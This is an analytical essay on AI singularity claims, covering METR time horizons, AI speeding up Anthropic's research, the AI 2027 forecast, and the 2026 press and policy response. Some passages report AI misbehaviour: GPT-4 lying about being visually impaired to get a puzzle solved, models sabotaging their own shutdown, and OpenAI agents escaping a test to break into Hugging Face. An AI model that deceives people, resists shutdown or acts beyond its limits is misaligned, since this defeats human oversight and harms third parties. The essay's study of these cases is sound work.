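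Economists also disagree about whether AI has begun to raise productivity. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, saw signs that it had in revised figures for 2025. The revision cut the number of jobs American employers had added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, yet the economy had kept growing, so each worker was producing more. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom* replies that slower hiring inflates measured productivity. It tests six measures of each industry's exposure to AI and finds that none predicted where productivity had accelerated by 2024. That is good evidence against an early effect of AI, but the data end before companies had today's systems.

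Growth within the AI industry is already explosive. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that quality-adjusted American AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while spending on AI computing grew by about 140 per cent a year. Most of the difference comes from cheaper and better computing. If an answer of the same quality costs a tenth of what it did last year, the same spending counts as ten times the output, even if customers have little use for the extra answers. An industry can therefore grow twentyfold in a year without much effect on the rest of the economy, as Nordhaus's theory predicts when substitution is difficult.

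### Thorstad's five doubts

David Thorstad accepted, for the sake of argument, that machines might reach human-level intelligence. He gave five reasons to doubt that they could then improve as fast as Bostrom's model requires, doubling in 7.5 months and growing a thousandfold in 17.9.

He first argued that sustained growth at such speeds is so unusual that advocates need very strong evidence for it, not just an argument that it is possible. His other reasons explain why growth usually slows.

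The best measured of Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easy fish first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. Chip makers kept Moore's law going only by increasing their research effort by about 7 per cent a year.

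Progress can also stall at a single bottleneck. For example, slow trials limit how much AI can speed up drug development. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Nordhaus was less worried about such limits. He calculated that the energy needed for one computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s, so an economy might grow very fast without using much more of every resource.

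Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Felten had pointed this out for chess. Thorstad adds that in Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power also brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown as fast, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks what that could mean.

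Thorstad found little in the arguments for a singularity to outweigh these doubts. Chalmers argued that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they could design. Thorstad replied that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. According to Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom also assumed that a roughly constant research effort doubled computer capacity every 18 months, when in fact the effort had grown enormously.

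Readers of the summary answered that growth can accelerate even when ideas get harder to find. A standard model of research shows how. Let *A* be the level of AI technology and *S* the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of *A* is

*g = k × S^λ / A^β*

where *k* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. Human research effort grows slowly, so a high *β* soon brings growth down. But if AI systems do the research, *S* can rise in step with *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A* raised to the power *λ* − *β*. With *λ* at 1 and *β* at 0.5, growth doubles whenever *A* quadruples. With *β* at 1.5, it halves.

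Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) makes a similar argument from history. For most of the last 10,000 years, he writes, more output supported more people, who had more ideas and produced more output. Growth stopped accelerating when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restart the process, because companies can build more of them as output grows. A defender of Thorstad replied under Harris's summary that diminishing returns were never meant to be decisive, and that advocates still had to give strong reasons to expect faster growth. That is fair, but the model at least shows which numbers they would have to measure.

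### METR's time horizon

Thorstad invited advocates to name a measure of performance that grew exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet supplied a plausible one. A year later METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed a good candidate, the 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a system should complete half the time.

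Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs it about eight times on each one. It then fits a curve to the results. One way to write that curve is

*P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of one hour has an 80 per cent chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a four-hour one. A horizon of one hour therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably replace a person for an hour.

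| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time had been about six and a half months since 2019 and about three months since 2024. Later estimates for the period since 2024 were closer to four months.

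METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable on this set of tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and the best models complete most of those. The tasks are therefore too short to show where these models would fail half the time. If a model completes eight out of ten 16-hour tasks and *b* is 1, its horizon is 64 hours. One more success raises the estimate to 144 hours. The shape of the curve also affects the estimate. With eight successes and *b* at 0.7, the horizon would be 116 hours. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in how it fitted the curve cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier models less.

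In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described METR's attempt to extend the range to longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. The new measurements are less precise, however, because METR estimated how long the longest tasks would take people instead of timing them all.

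METR also added tasks that a program can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Engineers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier in coding and mathematics than in choosing a research question. The trend in time horizons may therefore hold for checkable tasks but overstate how soon AI could run a research programme.

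Thorstad's last doubt looks weaker after these results, because performance on this scale has grown exponentially for years. But a steady doubling time doesn't show that AI is improving itself, since more money, chips and human researchers could produce the same curve.

### Epoch's index

METR's measure depends on one set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model at the same time, so that it can compare models that were given different tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by giving GPT-5 a score of 150.

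Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In the about thirteen months between the releases of GPT-5 and Astra, the best score rose at a rate of roughly 15 points a year. Epoch had found the same rate for 2024 and 2025, after a much slower rise before April 2024. On this measure, progress accelerated once and then held steady, whereas a singularity would require it to keep accelerating.

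That conclusion depends on the choice of scale, as Felten found with chess ratings. Nobody knows whether a rise from 150 to 166 is as large an improvement outside the tests as a rise from 134 to 150. A single score also hides differences between skills. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, which is probably the more useful skill for building better AI. Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software.

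### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then do the same, comes from AI companies. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted. In September it said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. The same month OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks lasting a few days, under human direction.

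If AI writes 80 per cent of the code but researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, research as a whole may hardly get faster. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 that autumn, and of about 1.7 times in its report on Haiku 5.5.

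Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff then examined the question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data about training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with employees. METR concluded in its 5 November report that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the acceleration was 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

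METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, Anthropic would have sped up only 1.2 times without AI, rather than 1.9 times. Researchers were still using AI mostly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model made them up to twelve times faster. METR gave those answers very little weight, because employees had put no effort into them and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

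This is the best evidence so far that AI is accelerating its own development, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to mark, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but said it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident.

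An acceleration of this size does not have to turn into an explosion, because gains that keep shrinking add up to a limit. If every improvement in AI helps researchers make another one *r* times as large, the total is

*1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)*

as long as *r* is less than 1. With *r* at 0.5, feedback doubles the original gain and then runs out. At 0.9 it multiplies the gain by ten. Only when *r* reaches 1 can the process continue without new help from people or more computers. In September 2026 the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's finding two months later is consistent with theirs, since a twofold acceleration is what a value of about 0.5 would produce. The more important unknown is whether *r* is rising as models take over more of the research.

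Mowshowitz drew a much more alarming conclusion. He thought a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and noted that METR's staff had not expected so large an acceleration. He also quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Surprise among informed people is a good reason to revise an estimate, but an extrapolation from a single year of faster progress is very unreliable.

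### Scoring AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Narayanan and Kapoor argued against, used the same idea to make a forecast with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems outperform the best programmers by early 2027, take over AI research and become superintelligent around the end of that year. The team presented this as a plausible course of events, and several members privately expected it to take longer.

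The forecast depended heavily on the shape of METR's curve. In one version of the team's model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, ten doublings take about 29 months, compared with 45 at a constant rate. Infinitely many of these shrinking intervals add up to only 45 months, so the horizon in this version becomes infinite after 45 months.

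Critics who examined the model in June 2025 objected that this shape, rather than the data, was producing the early dates. A system with a horizon a million times shorter needs only about 20 more doublings to reach the same level, and any number of doublings fits into the same 45 months. The starting point therefore hardly affects when the curve reaches infinity. The team expected acceleration because someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. But that is an argument about people, and the measurements available in 2025 fitted an ordinary exponential about as well as an accelerating curve.

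The team corrected some errors and released a new model in December 2025. It predicted full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that their first estimate may have been closer.

Early in 2026 the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that most of the events they had described were on schedule, but that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. For example, they had expected a score of 85 per cent on a popular programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best models reached about 75. If the whole scenario unfolded at 65 per cent of the predicted speed, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become 51, and superintelligence would arrive in the middle of 2029. Like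 Kurzweil, the forecasters graded their own predictions, but most of their numbers are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

The evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. Mowshowitz considers the twofold acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the scenario's curve greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Comparing the curve with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI, he found that the horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend implied. He also used data from Google but very little from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. The two men are measuring different things, and a company could speed up its research considerably with assistants that still fail at long, messy projects.

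The scenario's next prediction, which is easier to check, is that by March 2027 AI might complete programming tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80 per cent reliability. If Astra's horizon was 40 working hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about May 2028, but only at 50 per cent reliability. METR's exponential trend would therefore have to speed up greatly within months for the prediction to come true.

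### Chimpanzees and scheming

Time horizons and research speeds measure what AI systems can do, but warnings about these systems also depend on what they would try to do. Since 2023 researchers have run experiments to test whether models "scheme", meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute criticised this research in *Lessons from a Chimp*.

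They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and her trainers thought she had invented a name for it. She might instead have been signing separately for the water and the bird. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had raised another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, reviewed his videotapes and found that Nim was mostly copying his teachers to get food. Terrace published his doubts in 1979, and the field lost much of its funding.

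Summerfield and his colleagues saw the same faults in research on scheming. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often had no control condition, lacked a clear theory of what scheming is, and described models as if they had human desires. In a famous example from 2023, GPT-4 told a worker it had hired online that it was visually impaired, so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Many retellings left out that researchers had suggested hiring a worker and had operated the hiring website for the model. In other experiments, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then reported that it had broken rules to do so. Summerfield's team considered such experiments weak evidence that models scheme, but did not claim that models cannot do so.

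Defenders of the experiments can reply that intentions matter less for safety than for the study of apes. A model that sends a blackmail message because it is imitating a character in a thriller has still sent the message. This is a good answer when judging whether a system is safe to use today, but a much weaker one when predicting whether more capable systems will resist control, because a model that is playing a part may stop when the instructions change.

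Tests of that possibility have produced evidence for both sides. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group, reported that some models sabotaged a program that was about to shut them down mid-task. Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the sabotage stopped. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions. Most resisted less, but a few, including xAI's Grok 4, still sabotaged the shutdown in many runs even when explicitly told to allow it.

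## How the singularity was reported in 2026

In a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we're now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reporters had covered the singularity as a forecast for decades, and now had to cover a claim that it had arrived.

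### Before July

The subject was out of fashion early in the year. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described how people had stopped discussing the end of the world and started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

One exception was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in *Reason* magazine, Chilson (2026) called the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and objected that it offers a "daisy chain" of reasoning instead. Digital Liturgies' *About that viral AI article* compared the predictions in another widely shared text to a sales pitch. The blogger admitted that he mostly hadn't tried the latest models and relied on experience,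 since people had warned him of national ruin before every election and it had never come. That is a fair reason to distrust a confident tone, but he would have had to look at the models to know whether this prediction had better support.

In the spring someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. The attacker had joined an online chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns against advanced AI, and some people blamed the campaigners. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira debated the charge with Steven Balik, an investor who called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" for mentioning airstrikes in a 2023 article. Like Smalley's complaint that Drexler had scared children, the charge shifted the argument from the danger to the people describing it.

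### Altman's claim and three definitions

Altman said that people in AI used to discuss this moment "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way", and that he expected it to be "hugely positive". He had made much the same claim thirteen months earlier in his essay "The Gentle Singularity", writing that "the takeoff has started".

Three reports published on 27 July didn't mention the essay, so readers could easily think that something had just convinced Altman. The reports, which each defined "singularity" differently, were ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* and Mullick's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era* (2026), written for The American Bazaar.

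| | ABC News | The Jerusalem Post | Mullick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "singularity" | AI can improve itself, which brings rapid progress that may be hard to control | AI becomes better than people at producing results | AI advances so fast that people may struggle to understand, predict or control it |
| Outside experts | None | One, who thinks Altman may be right | "Divided", but none named |
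| Treatment of the claim | Attributes it to Altman without testing it | Calls it possibly well founded | Calls the question unresolved |

By The Jerusalem Post's definition, Altman's claim came true long ago for some tasks, since a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than people. The newspaper's expert, Yaniv Romano of the Technion in Israel, cited a mathematical problem that ChatGPT had solved and that a person without advanced training could not. That is weak evidence of a break in human history, because trained people also solve problems that untrained people can't. Romano also said, more usefully, that verifying a model's results takes much longer than generating them. That is a good reason to be slow to accept claims about what models have achieved, but the headline used Romano to support Altman's claim.

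ABC News's definition was closer to Good's and could be tested by measuring how much AI speeds up a company's own research. METR later found that AI had roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic, with people still directing the work, which falls well short of technology that improves itself unaided. ABC News reported no such figure. It presented the claim alongside the break-in, job cuts and a rival company's call for regulation, which showed readers why the claim might matter but not whether it was true.

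Mullick came closest to checking the claim. Mullick distinguished Altman's version of the singularity, in which people use AI tools to build better AI, from the traditional one, in which machines improve themselves, and noted that people still set the objectives, build the infrastructure and evaluate the results. But to find out which experts disagreed, readers had to follow a link to another publication. The link on Altman's comments led to an Al Jazeera article about the American bombing of Iran.

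The break-in made the claim sound more plausible than it should have. It showed that AI agents could act outside the limits their developers had set, which fits the part of each definition that concerns control. It did not show that AI was designing better AI or that progress was speeding up. A system can be hard to control without improving, as some computer viruses are.

By September at least one writer had gone back to the original sources. Telling the Future, a forecaster's newsletter, explained Vinge's prediction and kept Good's condition that the machine be docile. The forecaster concluded, "I don't know whether we're approaching a singularity", but he still considered the moment dangerous because he thought the world was unprepared for large numbers of AI agents.

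### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of this happening within the next ten years above 10 per cent.

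In Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economist Noah Smith called this the week AI safety "hit the big time". He wasn't sure why. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic earlier in 2026, all with similar warnings. Smith suggested that people were reacting to the Hugging Face attack, to AI having just solved a famous mathematical problem, or to better models. OpenAI had announced the mathematical result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, the day Coxon posted, so nobody can separate its effect from that of his post.

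The two Anthropic researchers gave different deadlines, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the risk is exactly 10 per cent over ten years and the same in every year. By the end of 2030, about 4.3 years after Coxon's post, it would be

*1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.044*

or 4.4 per cent. A reporter who attached Hubinger's figure to Coxon's deadline would therefore more than double the risk. Hubinger may expect the danger to come early or late rather than evenly, but he would have to say so before anyone could convert his estimate.

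Employees of AI laboratories also published a warning, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay with almost the same title, calling for slower progress. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers published a paper that month, which the Brazilian magazine Exame reported under a headline saying that AI's pace could become uncontrollable. The paper itself was more cautious, stating that some tentative extrapolations suggested AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

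Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complained that journalists had hardly asked how Coxon and Hubinger knew what they claimed. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." The complaint was fair, since the presenter could at least have asked Hinton how anyone arrives at 10 per cent. Prospect also quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who objected that news coverage treated people in the industry as the experts and put critics in a "sceptics box". But Prospect then argued that the real answer to the warnings concerns framing rather than probabilities. Changing the frame might lead journalists to interview different people, but it can't show that the danger is small.

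Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* did ask where the percentages came from. Its author thought that AI researchers were putting numbers on something they had no method for estimating. He also reported an objection from Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields where they imagine the catastrophe starting. This is a good objection because reporters can act on it, for example by asking a virologist about the risk of an engineered plague. Marcus still considered Coxon's account of the companies plausible, though he thought it exaggerated what AI would do soon.

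Singal wrote *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* the week OpenAI said it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. Singal said that superintelligence "doesn't have a precise definition, but we seem to be approaching it", though without a definition nobody can tell how far away it is.

### Mark O'Connell and other doubters

Mark O'Connell had heard these warnings long before most reporters. He spent months listening to transhumanists and people worried about AI in San Francisco, London and Oxford for his 2017 book *To Be a Machine*. In a September essay for The Irish Times, he recalled that AI was then "basically an abstract notion" and that the people who feared it were a small group around Nick Bostrom. He wrote that their ideas "are no longer remotely fringe".

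O'Connell had not believed them then and still didn't. He accepted that AI had become much more powerful and took some dangers seriously, including attempts to use Anthropic's chatbot to make biological weapons. But he thought that talk of extinction helped companies raise money, because investors would assume that a product able to destroy humanity could also do extraordinary things for its owners. He read Bostrom's paperclip machine as a metaphor for capitalism, which pursues profit and treats people as raw material. He disclosed that Anthropic owed him several thousand dollars from a copyright settlement.

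His essay is good evidence of how far the ideas had spread, since he could compare the same beliefs ten years apart, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they are true. A story that is a good metaphor for capitalism can also describe a real fault in software, and his explanation of who profits from the fear applies whether or not the fear is justified.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attacked the idea that the warnings were a marketing trick. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. He added that several company heads had issued the same warnings before they had companies. This rebuts the claim that the companies invented the fear, but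 not O'Connell's earlier, more modest claim that the fear feeds the hype, which could be true even if everyone who expresses the fear is sincere.

Another doubter, the entrepreneur Kaplan, called extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that exists mainly because of films, and ranked it with an alien landing, in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He still took the technology seriously, and has argued that something like general AI may already exist. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, also denied that the leading companies could build superintelligence.

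However, fiction shapes hopes for AI as well as fears. In The Free Press, the historian Niall Ferguson recommended science fiction as a guide to AI, arguing that no earlier invention could have replaced people altogether. He noted that Musk had openly taken his ideas about AI's effects from the novels of Iain M. Banks. Rejecting forecasts because they came from fiction would therefore mean rejecting Musk's optimism too.

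The old comparison with religion also returned, this time from inside the industry. After reports that Anthropic had spent months consulting religious leaders about its models' morals, Altman said he was "very uncomfortable" with people who ascribed "religious force" to AI. NDTV's *OpenAI Vs Anthropic*, which quoted him, also reported that President Trump had repeatedly called fears about AI a "hoax". Trump's stated reason for not slowing down was that China would otherwise win the race, an argument that would be just as strong if the fears were justified.

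Zvi wrote in *AI #189* that by October, opponents of the warnings were mainly attacking the people and groups associated with them, above all effective altruists. He is one of the worried writers, but anyone can check his observation against the arguments people made.

### The Pinker–Alexander letters

Steven Pinker, who in 2008 had seen no reason to expect a singularity, was still making a similar case. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him calling discussions of the threat "unmoored" from psychology, evolutionary biology and "real AI". He had also argued with Alexander before. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that Pinker was more impressed by the mistakes of the language model GPT-3, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

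On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologised for any offence but repeated that most of the doom scenarios were "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip machine. He wrote that if the two were to bet, it should be on verifiable predictions rather than on an audience's vote.

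Pinker opened by arguing that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single power and extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He considers intelligence a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander soon replied, beginning with Pinker's record of predictions. By his account, Pinker had guessed in 2022 that larger models would go on failing at simple sums about trophies on a table, and GPT-4 soon solved them. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the models' common sense would improve exponentially. Pinker had already admitted underestimating what language models would be able to do, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his letter. Those mistakes are a good reason to discount his predictions about the next models, but they don't refute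 his view of what intelligence is.

Alexander therefore also cited evidence that abilities go together. Psychologists have found a general factor in the test scores of people, and similar patterns in rats and primates. For AI, he cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on a benchmark. The correlation between the factor and a test score is then

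*√0.8 ≈ 0.89*

and the typical error in predicting the score is √0.2, or about 0.45 standard deviations. A model one standard deviation better overall should therefore do about 0.9 standard deviations better on a given test, but could easily do half a standard deviation better or worse than that.

This is strong evidence that existing models improve broadly. It doesn't show that they have one underlying ability, because companies add data and computing power to every new generation, which could raise many separate skills at once. Pinker's point about experiments also can't be settled by test scores, since a better planner might need fewer experiments but would still have to wait for the results.

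Alexander answered the conceptual objection with a joke paper from 2017 that "proved" machines could never be larger than people, since size has many dimensions. He wrote that a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person, even if it is hard to say whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one. This shows that "smarter than a human" can be meaningful, but the ship is an easy case because it exceeds a person in length, height and weight, while current AI does not exceed people at everything. Alexander agreed that AI is uneven, and expected further progress to lift even its weakest skills above the human level. He argued that nobody has a good reason to put the ceiling on AI's abilities just below that level. He is right, but past progress doesn't show that the ceiling is far above it either.

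Pinker also argued, in IT之家's summary, that the paperclip scenario confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. This is the most important disagreement, since a harmless superintelligence would be no reason for alarm. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such a wish, because a machine could seek control as a means to some other goal. The break-in is a small example, since by OpenAI's account its agents apparently attacked Hugging Face only because it might hold material useful for the test. But it doesn't show that such behaviour would grow into an attempt to take over the world. Pinker himself lists poorly controlled agents among the real dangers, along with cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

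*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a much longer reply of 23 November, opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which machines kill almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027, the authors' most likely year, was only about six weeks away. But *AI 2027* puts the arrival of extremely capable AI in that year, and the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030. *AI 2027* also has an ending in which people survive. Pinker acknowledges that the authors' median dates were later.

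*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in her voice, lists further points from both men. The table shows what kind of evidence bears on the main points.

| Question | Pinker | Alexander | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is intelligence one quantity? | No, it is a mechanism suited to particular problems | Close enough to say that one system is smarter | Concepts, though test data help |
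| Will AI surpass people at everything? | He doubted earlier forecasts of rapid improvement | Yes, if it keeps improving | Data from future models |
| Would a machine's need for chips and electricity protect people? | Yes | No, people will hand over the power | Data on how people use AI |
| Do extinction percentages mean anything? | They are "moods with decimal points" | Yes, rough calculation is useful | Concepts, until forecasters have a record |
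| Does a machine's possible suffering matter? | Concern about it is "depraved" | It deserves attention | Concepts and values |

Pinker's phrase about moods is partly fair, because Alexander's published estimates of the risk range from one in five to one in three. But a rough estimate can still guide a decision, since anyone who accepted either figure would want strong precautions. The two men agree on more than their tone suggests. Robbins notes that both consider AI dangerous and want it regulated. Pinker favours careful engineering, independent oversight and legal liability, while Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow down.

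### What governments did

Some government action began before the incidents that seemed to have prompted it. In June, a month before the break-in became public, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government evaluate AI products before wide release. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public at the end of September, after the summer's incidents, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

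The Senate's actions have the clearest link to the break-in. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack in September. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* records that Chris Painter of METR testified to senators on September 30 about incidents involving AI agents. No official is known to have cited Altman's remark about the singularity as a reason for acting.

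On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary commitment, unenforceable in court, to internal controls and outside audits. It came less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, but the timing alone doesn't show that the essay prompted it. Trump described the agreement as an accord on "Super Intelligence", a term he took from people whose fears he called a hoax, and in October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

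Not all officials who took the warnings seriously wanted to slow AI development. Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who found Coxon's words "scary as hell" but called a pause impossible because China would not stop. China rejected Amodei's call to slow development. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules existed.

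In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He feared that people could lose control of self-improving machines, and urged the industry to change course. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Sanders responded by citing Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction and repeating his call for a ban. Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress could not wait until 2027.

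Common Dreams treated Wang's post mainly as grounds for regulation and did not examine his claim that superintelligence was coming. It quoted Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. The article also reported that experts and laymen agreed it was reckless to rush ahead. A few paragraphs earlier, it quoted the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who saw "no risk superintelligence is coming" and instead feared the people who control the software.
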